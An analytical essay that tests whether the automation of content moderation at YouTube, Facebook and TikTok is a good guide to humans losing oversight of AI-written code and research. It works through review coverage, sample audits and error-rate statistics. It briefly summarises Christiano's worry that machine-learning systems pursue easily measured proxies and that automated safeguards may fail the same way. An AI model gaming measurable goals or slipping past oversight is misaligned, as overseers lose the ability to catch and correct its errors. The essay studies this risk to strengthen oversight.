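# Is the automation of content moderation a good analogue for losing oversight of AI work?

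## The claim, the replies and how to test an analogy

Content moderation means deciding whether users' posts, videos, comments or accounts break a platform's rules or the law, and acting on that decision. In the early years of social media, people did most of this work. A user reported a post, and an employee or contractor reviewed it and made a decision. Software now makes most of these decisions on the large platforms.

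Some people think this history previews what will happen to AI-produced work, meaning code, analyses or research results that are produced mainly by AI and that other people will rely on. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. People still check much AI-produced work before anyone depends on it. If software displaced the people who checked posts, it may also displace the people who check code and research, and then perhaps nobody will be able to notice when the AI gets something wrong.

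### How a large platform moderates

A platform starts with rules that people write. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* says these policies are meant to tell users what the platform expects and how it will respond to violations, and to guide both individual decisions and the design of the moderation systems. Platforms often have longer internal documents as well as the public ones, and moderation also depends on their staff's unwritten norms and engineering choices. So even when software makes every removal, it relies on a good deal of earlier human judgement.

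Next, software compares new uploads with material that people have already judged and applies their judgement to any copies, so no new judgement is needed. The usual technique is hashing, which turns an image or video into a short string of characters, so that a platform can recognise a copy without storing the original. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) dates YouTube's matching system for copyright to 2007 and PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for finding images of child sexual abuse, to 2009.

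Material that nobody has seen before goes to a classifier, a model that has learned to sort posts into categories from examples, usually ones labelled by people. Tom Cunningham's *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) traces text classifiers from models that represented single words, through networks such as BERT (2018) that represent whole sentences, to the "zero-shot" language models of 2023 onwards, which can apply a rule without a training set made for it. A classifier produces a confidence level for each post, and the platform decides what to do at each level. In the hate speech systems that Kayyali describes, software removes a post by itself only at very high confidence and sends less certain cases to a person.

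The threshold the platform sets affects both precision, the share of removed items that did break the rules, and recall, the share of all rule-breaking items that the system found. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Kayyali warns that a company that calls a classifier "99% accurate" could mean either of these measures or something else.

The doubtful cases join a queue for human reviewers, along with many user reports. How much reaches the queue varies by subject. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) infers this from how quickly labels appear on the social network Bluesky. Labels that appear in bulk within seconds probably come from software, while labels that take hours or days probably involve people, and the kinds of label divide clearly between these two groups. Delay is only a proxy for human involvement, since an automated system can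 also be slow.

The last step is the appeal, in which an affected person asks for another review of the decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report on their moderation and give users ways to contest it.

If a platform lowers the confidence its software needs to act alone, people review fewer posts, even though the rules are the same and users can appeal as before. The amount people review and the control they have can therefore change independently, and much of the disagreement about the analogy stems from this distinction.

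### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument from moderation to AI-produced work goes roughly like this:

1. People once judged most reported posts. As the number of posts grew and the cost of reviewers pressed on platforms, software took over most of those judgements.
2. The same pressures, volume and cost, act on the human checking of AI-produced work.
3. Where the same pressures act, the same result will follow.
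4. So people will stop evaluating most AI-produced work.
5. People who stop evaluating work lose oversight of it.
6. So people will lose oversight of AI-produced work.

The analogy as presented here is a reconstruction. The AI safety literature does not seem to contain a standard statement of it, although most of its parts appear there separately.

*Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, an article in the journal Big Data & Society, describes scale as a frequent justification for automated moderation and questions whether platforms should automate it even if they can do it well. But the fact that platforms cite volume doesn't show that volume caused them to automate, since a company that mainly wanted to cut its wage bill would cite it too.

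At least one company already faces this pressure with AI-produced work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that once the tool wrote the code, reviewing it became the bottleneck, and Anthropic responded with a team of Claude instances. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human code review has become the constraint there.

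*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes a general way that review can fail. Suppose that reviewers or their organisations are held responsible for errors, that review capacity grows slowly, and that an open population of submitters can easily produce more. Review then "becomes nominal" once volume stays above capacity. Social media fits this description closely. A software company fits it less well because it both runs the AI systems and employs the reviewers, so it could slow the systems down, though it might not choose to.

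### The nearest published parallels

The closest published parallel concerns AI red teaming, in which people deliberately attack an AI system to find its faults before someone else exploits them. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) call the history of content moderation a "cautionary parallel" for the push to automate red teaming. By their account, platforms recruited people to review a growing mass of harmful posts, decided they were too expensive, and turned to automation to cut costs and raise volume. Moderators then had to work faster without more support. Many left and some sued. Zhang, Suh and colleagues consider it unclear whether automation made moderation more effective. They say it could even add to the human workload, since people have to review the acceptable posts that software wrongly flags.

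Zhang and colleagues draw a fairly modest conclusion from this. They write that if red teaming follows the same path, its developers risk missing the chance to use technology to build up red teamers' skill. They also worry that the well-meant wish to spare people distressing material tends to turn into a choice between full automation and none, which may take away red teamers' ability to provide "meaningful oversight". That one remark comes close to the larger claim, but it is a conditional warning, and they give no figures for how much people reviewed before and after automation. They propose a hybrid in which automation handles the obvious cases and experts keep the rest. The comparison does bear on oversight, since red teaming is itself a way of checking AI systems, but they draw mostly on their own research with content workers and care most about those workers' skill and agency.

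A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team makes a different comparison in *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an undated post on the blog of Forum AI, a company that evaluates language models. The writer argues that AI safety teams are quickly repeating fifteen years of disputes over moderation, and that platforms spent too long debating whether a given post should stay up when they should have asked what sort of information environment they wanted. The piece does not discuss the reduction of human review.

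Paul Christiano raised the underlying worry about oversight earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, from goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Machine learning is good at pursuing measurable goals because it can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Christiano expects people to patch the measures for a while, until the patching becomes too complex for human reasoning. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He adds that if AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the safeguards against them will also need to be automated, and could then fail in the same way.

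Christiano never mentions content moderation, but moderation has its own easily measured goals. Kayyali recounts that in August 2017 Google announced that over 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the past month had come down before any person flagged them. Google did not say how many of the removals were wrong. A system could raise that percentage while deleting more legitimate videos.

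### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The fourth step of the argument, the weak conclusion, is about review coverage, which is the share of items that a person examines before or soon after they take effect. The sixth step, the strong conclusion, is about effective oversight, which is people's ability to notice wrong outputs and get them corrected, whatever share they review. Someone can accept that coverage will fall and still deny that oversight will fall too. For instance, a sample audit, in which people carefully review randomly chosen decisions, can reveal the error rate of a system whose output nobody could read in full.

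*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in a way that allows the same separation. People have oversight of AI research and development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. On this account, the important quantity is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people achieve. Automation could narrow the gap, because it could give researchers more time for checking, it leaves detailed logs that human work does not, and more capable systems may make fewer errors. It could also widen the gap by producing more work that needs review, by producing results that people cannot follow, or by depriving researchers of the hands-on familiarity with the work that lets them spot mistakes. The gap could therefore narrow or widen as coverage falls.

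Steady review coverage doesn't guarantee steady attention either. Bodkin and colleagues studied proposed code changes in open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. Among changes with no detected AI use, excluding those from accounts that submit in bulk, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, while the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its starting level. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a change twice as long does not always need twice the discussion, but anyone tracking only coverage would have missed the decline.

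### Two replies

One reply is that the argument overstates how much people gave up in moderation. In a talk covered in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Dave Willner divides moderation into establishing values and classifying content by them. He thinks people are bad at moderation and that classifying is much harder than establishing values. In these terms, software took over a large part of the classifying, while people continued to write the rules, audit samples and hear appeals. The fifth step of the argument could therefore be false even if the first four are true.

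This seems right, but writing the rules gives people control only if they can find out whether the software follows them. In moderation, some of that information comes from users, who can see that their video has disappeared and can often tell that the removal was a mistake. Kayyali credits a project of the Syrian Archive, which preserves records of human rights abuses, with helping to restore more than 650,000 pieces of documentation that platforms had taken down. No one is similarly aggrieved by a subtly wrong statistical analysis, and the person who asked for it may be quite happy with it.

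Other critics of the analogy argue that the items under review are too different. Posts are short, and a reviewer can usually judge one quickly, whereas an expert may need days to judge a codebase or a scientific result. (Some posts are also hard to judge. Cunningham distinguishes internal properties, which a reviewer can judge from the content alone, from external ones, which depend on facts outside it.) If the items differ this much, we may learn little about code and research from what happened to posts.

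But the greater difficulty of reviewing AI work may also protect human reviewers from being replaced. To replace them with software, a company needs reference judgements, meaning human verdicts, tests or proofs against which it can score the software. Platforms had human verdicts in bulk. If each verdict takes an expert three days, a company has few examples with which to train the software or show that it works, so it may have to keep the human reviewers.

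A company may instead release AI work without checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this choice with two costs: the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, and the cost of verifying the result, which rises when feedback is slow and expertise is scarce. Early uses of AI clustered around chatbots and images, where a person can verify the output at almost no cost. For longer tasks the two costs diverge. According to the paper, the verification bottleneck "does not stop deployment", and economic pressure favours releasing unverified work. On this model, people lose oversight of hard-to-judge work sooner than they lost oversight of posts, even if no automated reviewer is good enough to replace them.

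Which of these happens probably depends on whether the work has to wait for the check. If an expert must approve the work before it ships, difficulty slows the output and the expert stays involved, but if it can ship without approval, difficulty is a reason to stop checking. Most social media posts go live without waiting for a person, so moderation is a poor guide to what happens when approval is compulsory. Difficulty may also not be the first threat to oversight. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to threaten human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. If so, code is more like posts than the reply implies.

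### How to test an analogy

Philosophers have a fairly well-developed account of when to believe an argument from analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the form of such an argument. The arguer lists known similarities between a source (here, moderation) and a target (AI-produced work), observes a further feature in the source, and concludes that the target has it or will have it too. Relevant known differences count against the conclusion.

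Counting similarities does little to show whether an analogy is sound. In an example the entry borrows from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared structure has nothing to do with why swans flock.

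In her work on scientific analogies in the 1960s, Mary Hesse required a causal link in the source between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. She also required that no essential property of the source be known to be missing from the target. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and for Hesse that analogy became unacceptable when they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the fluid theory. Bartha thinks her conditions are too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and correctly predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning too, although he had no causal explanation linking those properties to attraction by points. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could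 hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

Whether the argument carries over from content moderation depends on why software replaced the reviewers. If volume and cost were enough to cause the change, it carries over well, since both are present in AI-produced work. If platforms could automate only because people had supplied millions of easily obtained verdicts to train and test the software, the scarcity of such verdicts in research is a critical difference. It matters less for code, much of which comes with tests that readily give verdicts of a sort. Automation may also have had causes with no clear counterpart in code review, such as the wish to spare reviewers from disturbing images, or European legislation that, by Kayyali's account, pushed platforms towards more automation.

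The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a common guideline that the weaker the conclusion, the more plausible the analogy. The prediction that coverage will fall needs only the pressures to carry over. The prediction that oversight will be lost needs, in addition, that whatever people retained in moderation either failed there or will be missing from AI-produced work. Evidence on both has to come from particular cases, five from moderation and two from AI-produced work, and each of them faces the same three questions:

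1. What share of the items did people review? This is review coverage, and it bears on the weak conclusion.
2. What control did people keep over the rules, the audits and the correction of mistakes? If they kept a lot, and it worked, the strong conclusion does not follow from the weak one.
3. Could people judge the item at all, and at what cost in time and expertise? Where they could not, a human reviewer may have added little oversight even when coverage was complete.

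## YouTube in 2020: automation expanded, then partly reversed

When a company automates a job, it is often hard to tell afterwards what the workers had contributed, because the software was improving at the same time. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic, not because its software had improved. This makes the episode a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing much as an experimenter would, but a rough one, because YouTube also changed how readily its software removed videos.

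Until then, software had mostly found suspect videos and people had mostly decided what to do with them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter. The main exceptions to human review, listed in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, are spam and re-uploads of videos that people have already judged. YouTube (2018) had claimed that machine learning meant "more people reviewing content, not fewer".

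YouTube announced in March that automated systems would "temporarily" start removing some content without human review. It warned that some removed videos would not break its rules and that appeals would take longer. Other platforms were making similar changes, and Michigan Public (2020) quoted Mark Zuckerberg's warning that Facebook might be "a little less effective in the near term".

### Why YouTube chose to remove too much

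When a system flags videos for people to check, many false alarms are acceptable because the reviewers will clear them. Without reviewers, the platform has to either leave doubtful videos up or delete them all, including the false alarms.

YouTube said it could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more rule-breaking videos up. It chose instead to "cast a wider net", knowing that it would remove some innocent videos, and so gave up precision to protect recall. It went furthest on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled and included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

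The reason YouTube gave was the safety of its users. There is something to this, since an appeal can restore a video but can't undo the harm to someone who has already watched a dangerous one. YouTube also made wrongful removals less costly to uploaders. It put extra staff on appeals, and it mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. (A strike stops a channel from posting for a week, and three within 90 days end the channel.)

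But a wrongful removal hurts the uploader, while missing a harmful video can hurt viewers and drive away the platform's advertisers. YouTube therefore had a commercial reason to prefer wrongful removals to missed videos, whatever weight it gave to safety.

### Removals, appeals and reinstatements

The figures for the first two quarters of 2020 come originally from YouTube's transparency report. Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals, The Verge (2020) gives the numbers of appeals and reinstatements, and YouTube's post gives the rates.

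| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | over 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | over 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Removals rose much less over the year than over the quarter. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives 8,988,500 removals for the same quarter of 2019, so the increase over a year was about 27%. The first-quarter total is also uncertain. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts it at 5.6 million rather than 6.1 million, and the lower figure fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

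The reinstatement rate is better evidence that the software was making more mistakes. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* reports that in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic, YouTube reinstated about 22% of the videos whose removal people appealed, though YouTube later revised its data for that quarter. The 50% rate is also slightly imprecise, because some of the reinstated videos came from appeals made in an earlier quarter.

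Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and people who think they have been wronged are presumably more likely to appeal than spammers are, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of all removals were mistakes. Reinstated videos made up about 1.4% of removals in the second quarter, up from about 0.7% in the first. The true error rate was probably higher than the reinstatement rate, since some people with a good case will not have appealed, especially when the removal carried no strike. The published figures are not enough to work out how much higher.

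Few other people could have noticed the mistakes either. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that over half of the removed videos came down before any user watched them, although Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) puts the share at 42%. For those videos, the uploader was usually the only person outside YouTube who could object.

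YouTube does run a sample audit, but it can only detect harmful videos that the software missed, not good videos that the software deleted. Reviewers judge a sample of videos that people have watched, and Google uses their verdicts to estimate the Violative View Rate, which is the share of views that went to videos that broke the rules. The audit had too few reviewers for four weeks in March and April 2020, so YouTube was less able to measure misses just as it changed how it handled them.

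The published figures also do not show how many of the removed videos a person reviewed. Screen Rant reports that software first flagged 10.85 million of the 11.4 million videos, or about 95%, compared with about 90% in the last quarter of 2019. Android Central mistakenly treated the earlier figure as the share removed "without any human involvement". Under YouTube's usual procedure, a person would have judged many of those videos after the software flagged them. The share that no person judged certainly rose in the second quarter, but YouTube did not say by how much.

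### Facebook made the opposite error

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March. With fewer reviewers, it acted on less suicide and self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020). On Instagram, the number of items it acted on fell from 1.3 million in the first quarter to about 277,000 in the second. On Facebook, the number fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*.

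Instagram's figures are more persuasive than Facebook's. Facebook's count had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. Reviewers were at work for most of that quarter, so something other than their absence must explain much of the drop.

Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, also explained why a shortage of reviewers could reduce the software's output. Facebook relied on reviewers to judge this material and to help improve the software that finds copies of it. If no reviewer has judged the first copy, the software may have nothing to match later copies against.

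By contrast, Facebook's enforcement against hate speech rose from 9.6 million pieces of content in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, which Rosen attributed to better detection and to automation in more languages. After the same loss of reviewers, enforcement fell in one category and rose sharply in another, depending on how far the company was willing to let software act alone.

Facebook also cut back on ways to learn of its mistakes. It could not always offer appeals, and it did not calculate how often users saw violent content or adult nudity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, pointed out that the number of appeals on Instagram then fell to zero. In the first quarter, users had successfully appealed 16,200 removals for child nudity and sexual exploitation. In the second, Instagram restored 10 items in that category, although its removals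 had fallen by only about half. Its software is unlikely to have become so much more accurate in three months.

One exception is that Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content that quarter. According to the EFF, user appeals prompted none of these restorations. Facebook must have found the errors another way, perhaps by discovering a single faulty rule and restoring all the posts removed under it.

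### The return to human review

In September 2020 YouTube began to give more decisions back to people. Mohan explained why in a Financial Times interview, which Low (2020) reposted as *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*. He said that software was good at finding potentially harmful videos but often not so good at deciding which to remove, and that trained people made more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. He still valued the software for handling clear-cut cases quickly.

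In the same article, Claire Wardle of First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, said machines were far from understanding something like a three-hour conspiracy video, and that "even humans struggle" with such material. So the reviewers were better judges than the software of 2020, but still imperfect.

The mistakes probably weren't the reason YouTube brought the reviewers back, though the Financial Times more or less said they were. YouTube had called the shift to automation temporary in March, before it had any figures on mistakes, and in August it was already sending returning reviewers to what it called the "highest impact areas". The mistakes may still have affected how quickly reviewers returned and which videos they got.

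Facebook's reviewers also came back, and Instagram's enforcement against suicide and self-injury content recovered. Instagram acted on 1.3 million pieces of this content in the third quarter, according to Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, and on 3.4 million in the fourth, according to The Verge. Hate speech enforcement on Facebook, which had grown with automation, stayed at about 22 million items in the third quarter as reviewers returned.

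### Does emergency automation persist?

In April 2020 the EFF warned that "protocols adopted in times of crisis often persist when the crisis is over", and asked platforms to commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review. Jillian York and Corynne McSherry wrote in EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that the warning had "proved prescient". They think automated moderation is now a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech, and that many of the safeguards civil society asked for are still not in place. They grant that it can spare people from looking at horrific material.

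They are surely right that automation is permanent, but it is less clear that the emergency made it so. Software already flagged about 90% of the videos that YouTube removed in late 2019. The share was 93% in the second quarter of 2022, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. In March 2025, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* page showed a share of about 96.5%, or 9.1 million of 9.5 million videos. The share seems to have been high before the pandemic, risen temporarily during it, and grown slowly over the whole period.

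These figures again cover only first detection, so they would not show whether YouTube had shifted many more final decisions to software since 2020. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) does give a count of decisions made without people, but only for notices from people and organisations in the EU who claim that content is illegal. In the first half of 2025 YouTube received 741,820 of these notices, most of them about copyright, and processed 221,631, about 30%, with no human involvement. That share can't be compared with 2020, and it excludes the removals YouTube makes on its own initiative.

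The surge in reversed decisions, at least, did not last. YouTube reinstated 26,483 videos in the third quarter of 2023, by the corrected count in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, compared with over 160,000 in the second quarter of 2020. Together with Facebook's hate speech figures, this suggests that companies kept the automation they thought worked and returned some of the decisions that had gone badly to human reviewers. The EFF could fairly reply that the companies decided what counted as working.

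### Which conditions made the reversal possible

In 2020 the human share of YouTube's moderation work fell abruptly and then partly recovered, whereas the simplest version of the analogy has it falling steadily as software improves. Three conditions seem to have helped the recovery: the errors were visible, people complained about them, and trained reviewers were still available.

Complaints can't have been essential to bringing reviewers back, because Facebook brought its reviewers back after almost shutting down appeals. They mattered more for correcting individual mistakes, as Instagram's 10 restorations suggest. A company needs some way to see its errors to know that a reversal is worth the money, but it can do that without complaints, as Facebook could when its own enforcement numbers collapsed.

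Trained reviewers seem to have been the essential condition, at least for a quick reversal. The other two conditions also depended on them, since people decided YouTube's appeals and judged the content in its sample audit. Without reviewers, more complaints would only have lengthened the queue. Replacing them would have taken a while. When Google committed in 2017 to having 10,000 people working on harmful content, it gave itself until the end of 2018.

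This limits how reassuring the case is. YouTube's reviewers were away because of a lockdown, and everyone expected them to return. Staff cuts, such as Meta's in 2026, come with no expectation that people will return. The episode also can't show whether volume and cost eventually lead companies to replace human reviewers, because neither caused this change. For AI-produced work, the case suggests asking whether an organisation that lets software approve its code still employs enough people who could take over the reviews again and have reviewed code recently enough to do it well.

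## TikTok in the European Union: fewer human reviews and the use of sample audits

YouTube's reviewers began to return within months, but TikTok's human workforce in the European Union has mostly shrunk. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in August 2026. By then software was making about 94% of its removals there with no human review. This decline is much closer to what the analogy predicts for AI-produced work than YouTube's loss of reviewers during lockdown. It can also help examine the reply that people can keep oversight through sample audits after they stop reviewing most decisions.

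The figures are public because of the DSA. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must report at least every six months on what they took down, who their moderators are and how accurate their automated systems are. The DSA does not require a particular number of moderators. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to the European Parliament, says that the DSA allows automated moderation as long as platforms are open about its use and accuracy. The EU therefore relies partly on published error rates instead of staffing rules, so it matters what those rates measure.

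### TikTok's figures since 2023

TikTok's software screens each video before anyone but the uploader can see it, and passes doubtful cases to moderators. Moderators also review videos that reach a certain number of views.

The first two rows of the table come from TikTok's own reports, TikTok (2023) for September 2023 and TikTok for the following quarter. For early 2024, the removals and the automated share come from Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024), and the accuracy comes from Euronews (2024). The later rows combine TikTok's announcements with coverage by the trade site Social Media Today. A dash means that none of these sources gives the figure.

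| Period | Items removed | Removed by software alone | Stated accuracy | EU moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.0 million | 45% | about 94% | 6,125 |
| October to December 2023 | 12.8 million | 49% | 98.6% | 6,287 |
| January to June 2024 | over 22 million | 80% | 99.1% | 6,354 |
| July to December 2024 | 22.7 million | – | 99.1% | 5,807 |
| January to June 2025 | 27.8 million | – | 99.2% | about 4,500 |
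| July to December 2025 | 112 million | 93.8% | 97.6% | 3,674 |
| January to June 2026 | about 104 million | 94.1% | – | 3,738 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first covers one month and the second covers three. The 2023 rows leave out advertisements, which the later ones include. TikTok also widened its counts over time, adding its online shop by the February post *Digital Services Act* (2025) and automated action against live streams by the August post of the same title (2025). The largest change came in the second half of 2025, when TikTok counted comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes. Removals quadrupled in its report for that period.

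Comments probably explain most of that jump, and they may be easier for software to judge than videos, but they can't explain the whole rise in automation. People were involved in about 6.9 million of the removals in the second half of 2025. Even if none of these were comments, and removals of everything else stayed at 27.8 million, software alone would still have handled about three quarters of the non-comment removals, compared with about half at the end of 2023.

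The amount of human work also fell, at least as measured by removals. People took part in about 2.2 million removals a month in late 2023 and about 1 million a month in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, removals by software alone rose from about 2 million a month to over 16 million. So the fourth step of the argument, that people stop evaluating most of the items, seems right for TikTok's removals.

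It is less clear what share of all posts people still examine. No measure of the automated share of removals counts reported videos that a moderator watches and leaves up, uploads that software passes without human review, or violations that nobody found. TikTok also restricted 60.7 million items in the last quarter of 2023, nearly five times the number it removed, for instance by keeping them out of its main feed. TikTok (2024) could therefore say that automation made "a large majority" of its moderation decisions in a period when software alone made just under half of the removals.

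### Whether "confirmed as correct" describes a sample audit

Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If TikTok confirmed them by auditing a sample, 97.6% is an estimate of precision. If it instead counted a removal as correct unless an appeal overturned it, the figure has the same weakness as YouTube's reinstatement rate, and the true precision is probably lower.

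In its first report, TikTok defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and ads that it did not reinstate, and put it at about 94%. But TikTok received 472,254 appeals that month and reinstated 267,140 items, or 57%, so accuracy by this definition should have been closer to 43%. (Some appeals were against human decisions, and some reinstatements belong to earlier months, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap.) Dividing the reinstatements by all removals gives an error rate of 6.6%, close to the 6% that TikTok stated, so TikTok probably counted removals that nobody appealed as correct.

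In the following quarter, stated accuracy rose to 98.6%. TikTok had changed the definition to the share of decisions "upheld or maintained", and had begun to count restrictions as well as removals. The number of items it reinstated was again more than half the number users appealed. Dividing those reinstatements by all removals and restrictions gives 1.3%, close to the stated error rate of 1.4%. The larger denominator could explain nearly all of the change, though the software may also have improved a little.

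The published wording for late 2025 doesn't make clear how TikTok measured accuracy. Global Dating Insights writes that TikTok confirmed the decisions "upon subsequent checks", but this is the site's own paraphrase, and such checks could include appeals. Stated accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.6%, as one would expect if TikTok had started to check removals that nobody had appealed. The drop could also be due to the comments or to the common reporting template that the Commission introduced that July.

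TikTok's worldwide figures give some reason to think that 97.6% is too high, at least for videos. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.36 million after further review, according to ITWeb. The reinstated videos were 4.8% of those removed, twice the EU error rate, and they include only the mistakes that somebody caught. But the worldwide figure also covers human removals and leaves out comments, so both rates could be right. The 97.6% can't be treated as the result of a sample audit without an account of how TikTok chose the decisions it checked.

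If it is a true precision, the number of mistakes follows from simple multiplication. Software alone removed 93.8% of 112 million items, and 2.4% of those removals were wrong:

112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

That makes about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

### A recall figure that probably isn't recall

The common template also requires platforms to report recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these figures for eight platforms. TikTok's data file lists an accuracy of 91.8%, a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8%.

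The recall is the same number as the share of removals that software made alone. TikTok most likely divided the number of violations that software dealt with by the number that TikTok dealt with in total. This would leave out violations that nobody found, even though the purpose of measuring recall is to find out how many there are.

The accuracy figure is further evidence of this. Accuracy normally includes correct decisions to leave a post up. TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploads worldwide, so these decisions should far outnumber the rest and push accuracy close to 100%. But TikTok's accuracy is 91.8%, lower than both its precision and its recall. Allowing for rounding, those two figures give an accuracy of 91.8% if the calculation excludes correct decisions to leave a post up.

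YouTube's figures in the same study show the opposite pattern, with a reported accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for users' videos. If these figures are taken literally, YouTube's software missed nearly every violation but was still almost always right, because most videos break no rule. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. YouTube may have defined recall in some unusual way, but accuracy is still a poor measure of how many violations a system misses.

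### What a random sample can establish

Whatever TikTok actually does, a sample audit of its removals would be cheap. Suppose that software is right in a proportion *p* of its removals, and that people check *n* of them, chosen at random. The standard error, which is roughly how far the sample's result will typically be from the truth, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and about 95% of the time the result will be within two standard errors of the truth. With a precision of 0.976 and 10,000 checks, the standard error is about 0.0015. The audit would therefore fix precision to within about 0.3 percentage points, somewhere between 97.3% and 97.9%.

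The formula does not include the number of removals, so ten thousand checks give the same margin for 1 million removals as for 105 million, roughly the number TikTok's software made on its own in the second half of 2025. The margin gets slightly better if the sample is a large part of the whole. The audit would put the number of wrongful removals between about 2.2 and 2.8 million, with people checking only one removal in 10,500. If each check took a minute, one person could finish in about a month, and a team of five could repeat the audit every week.

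So people can review a much smaller share of moderation decisions and still know the error rate. This is a serious problem for the fifth step of the argument, that people who stop evaluating work lose oversight of it.

It doesn't dispose of that step entirely, because effective oversight also requires people to get mistakes corrected. The 10,000 checks would turn up about 240 wrongful removals, and the other 2.5 million posts would stay down. If many of the 240 had a common cause, such as a symbol that the software misreads, TikTok could fix the fault and restore every post it affected, much as Facebook seems to have done with its 533,000 terrorism removals in 2020. When mistakes have no common cause, someone has to find them one at a time, which usually means the uploader complains.

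### What sampling misses

A sample of removals can measure only precision. To measure recall, people have to sample the posts the software left up, which is much harder because few of those posts break the rules.

If software removes 500 of every 100,000 uploads, about the share that TikTok removes worldwide, a precision of 97.6% means that 488 of the removals are correct. If one in every 1,000 of the remaining 99,500 posts also breaks the rules, the software misses about 100 violations. It then catches 488 of about 588 violations, a recall of 83%.

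An auditor who doesn't know this and checks 10,000 of the posts left up can expect to find about ten violations. But a count of ten is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18, so the auditor could say only that recall is between roughly 73% and 91%. The same amount of work measured precision to within 0.3 points. An auditor can do better by sampling more heavily from posts that the software rated as suspicious, but that helps only with violations that the software rates that way.

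Very rare faults are even harder to find with random checks. If a fault occurs once in every million decisions, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3 million. An auditor would therefore need about 3 million clean checks to rule out such a fault with 95% confidence. On TikTok, a fault that affected one removal in a million would cause about 100 wrongful removals among those 105 million, which would be bad for the people affected but not a disaster. The same rate matters more where a single failure does great harm, or where an attacker can look for the fault and trigger it on purpose.

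An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In late 2023 TikTok's error rates ranged from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. The rates seem to come from appeals, so the gap may only mean that Greek users appealed more. A random sample of removals could settle this, but getting a precise rate for every country would take a lot of reviewing. If a country has 1% of the removals, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, and the margin of error for that country will grow to about 3 percentage points.

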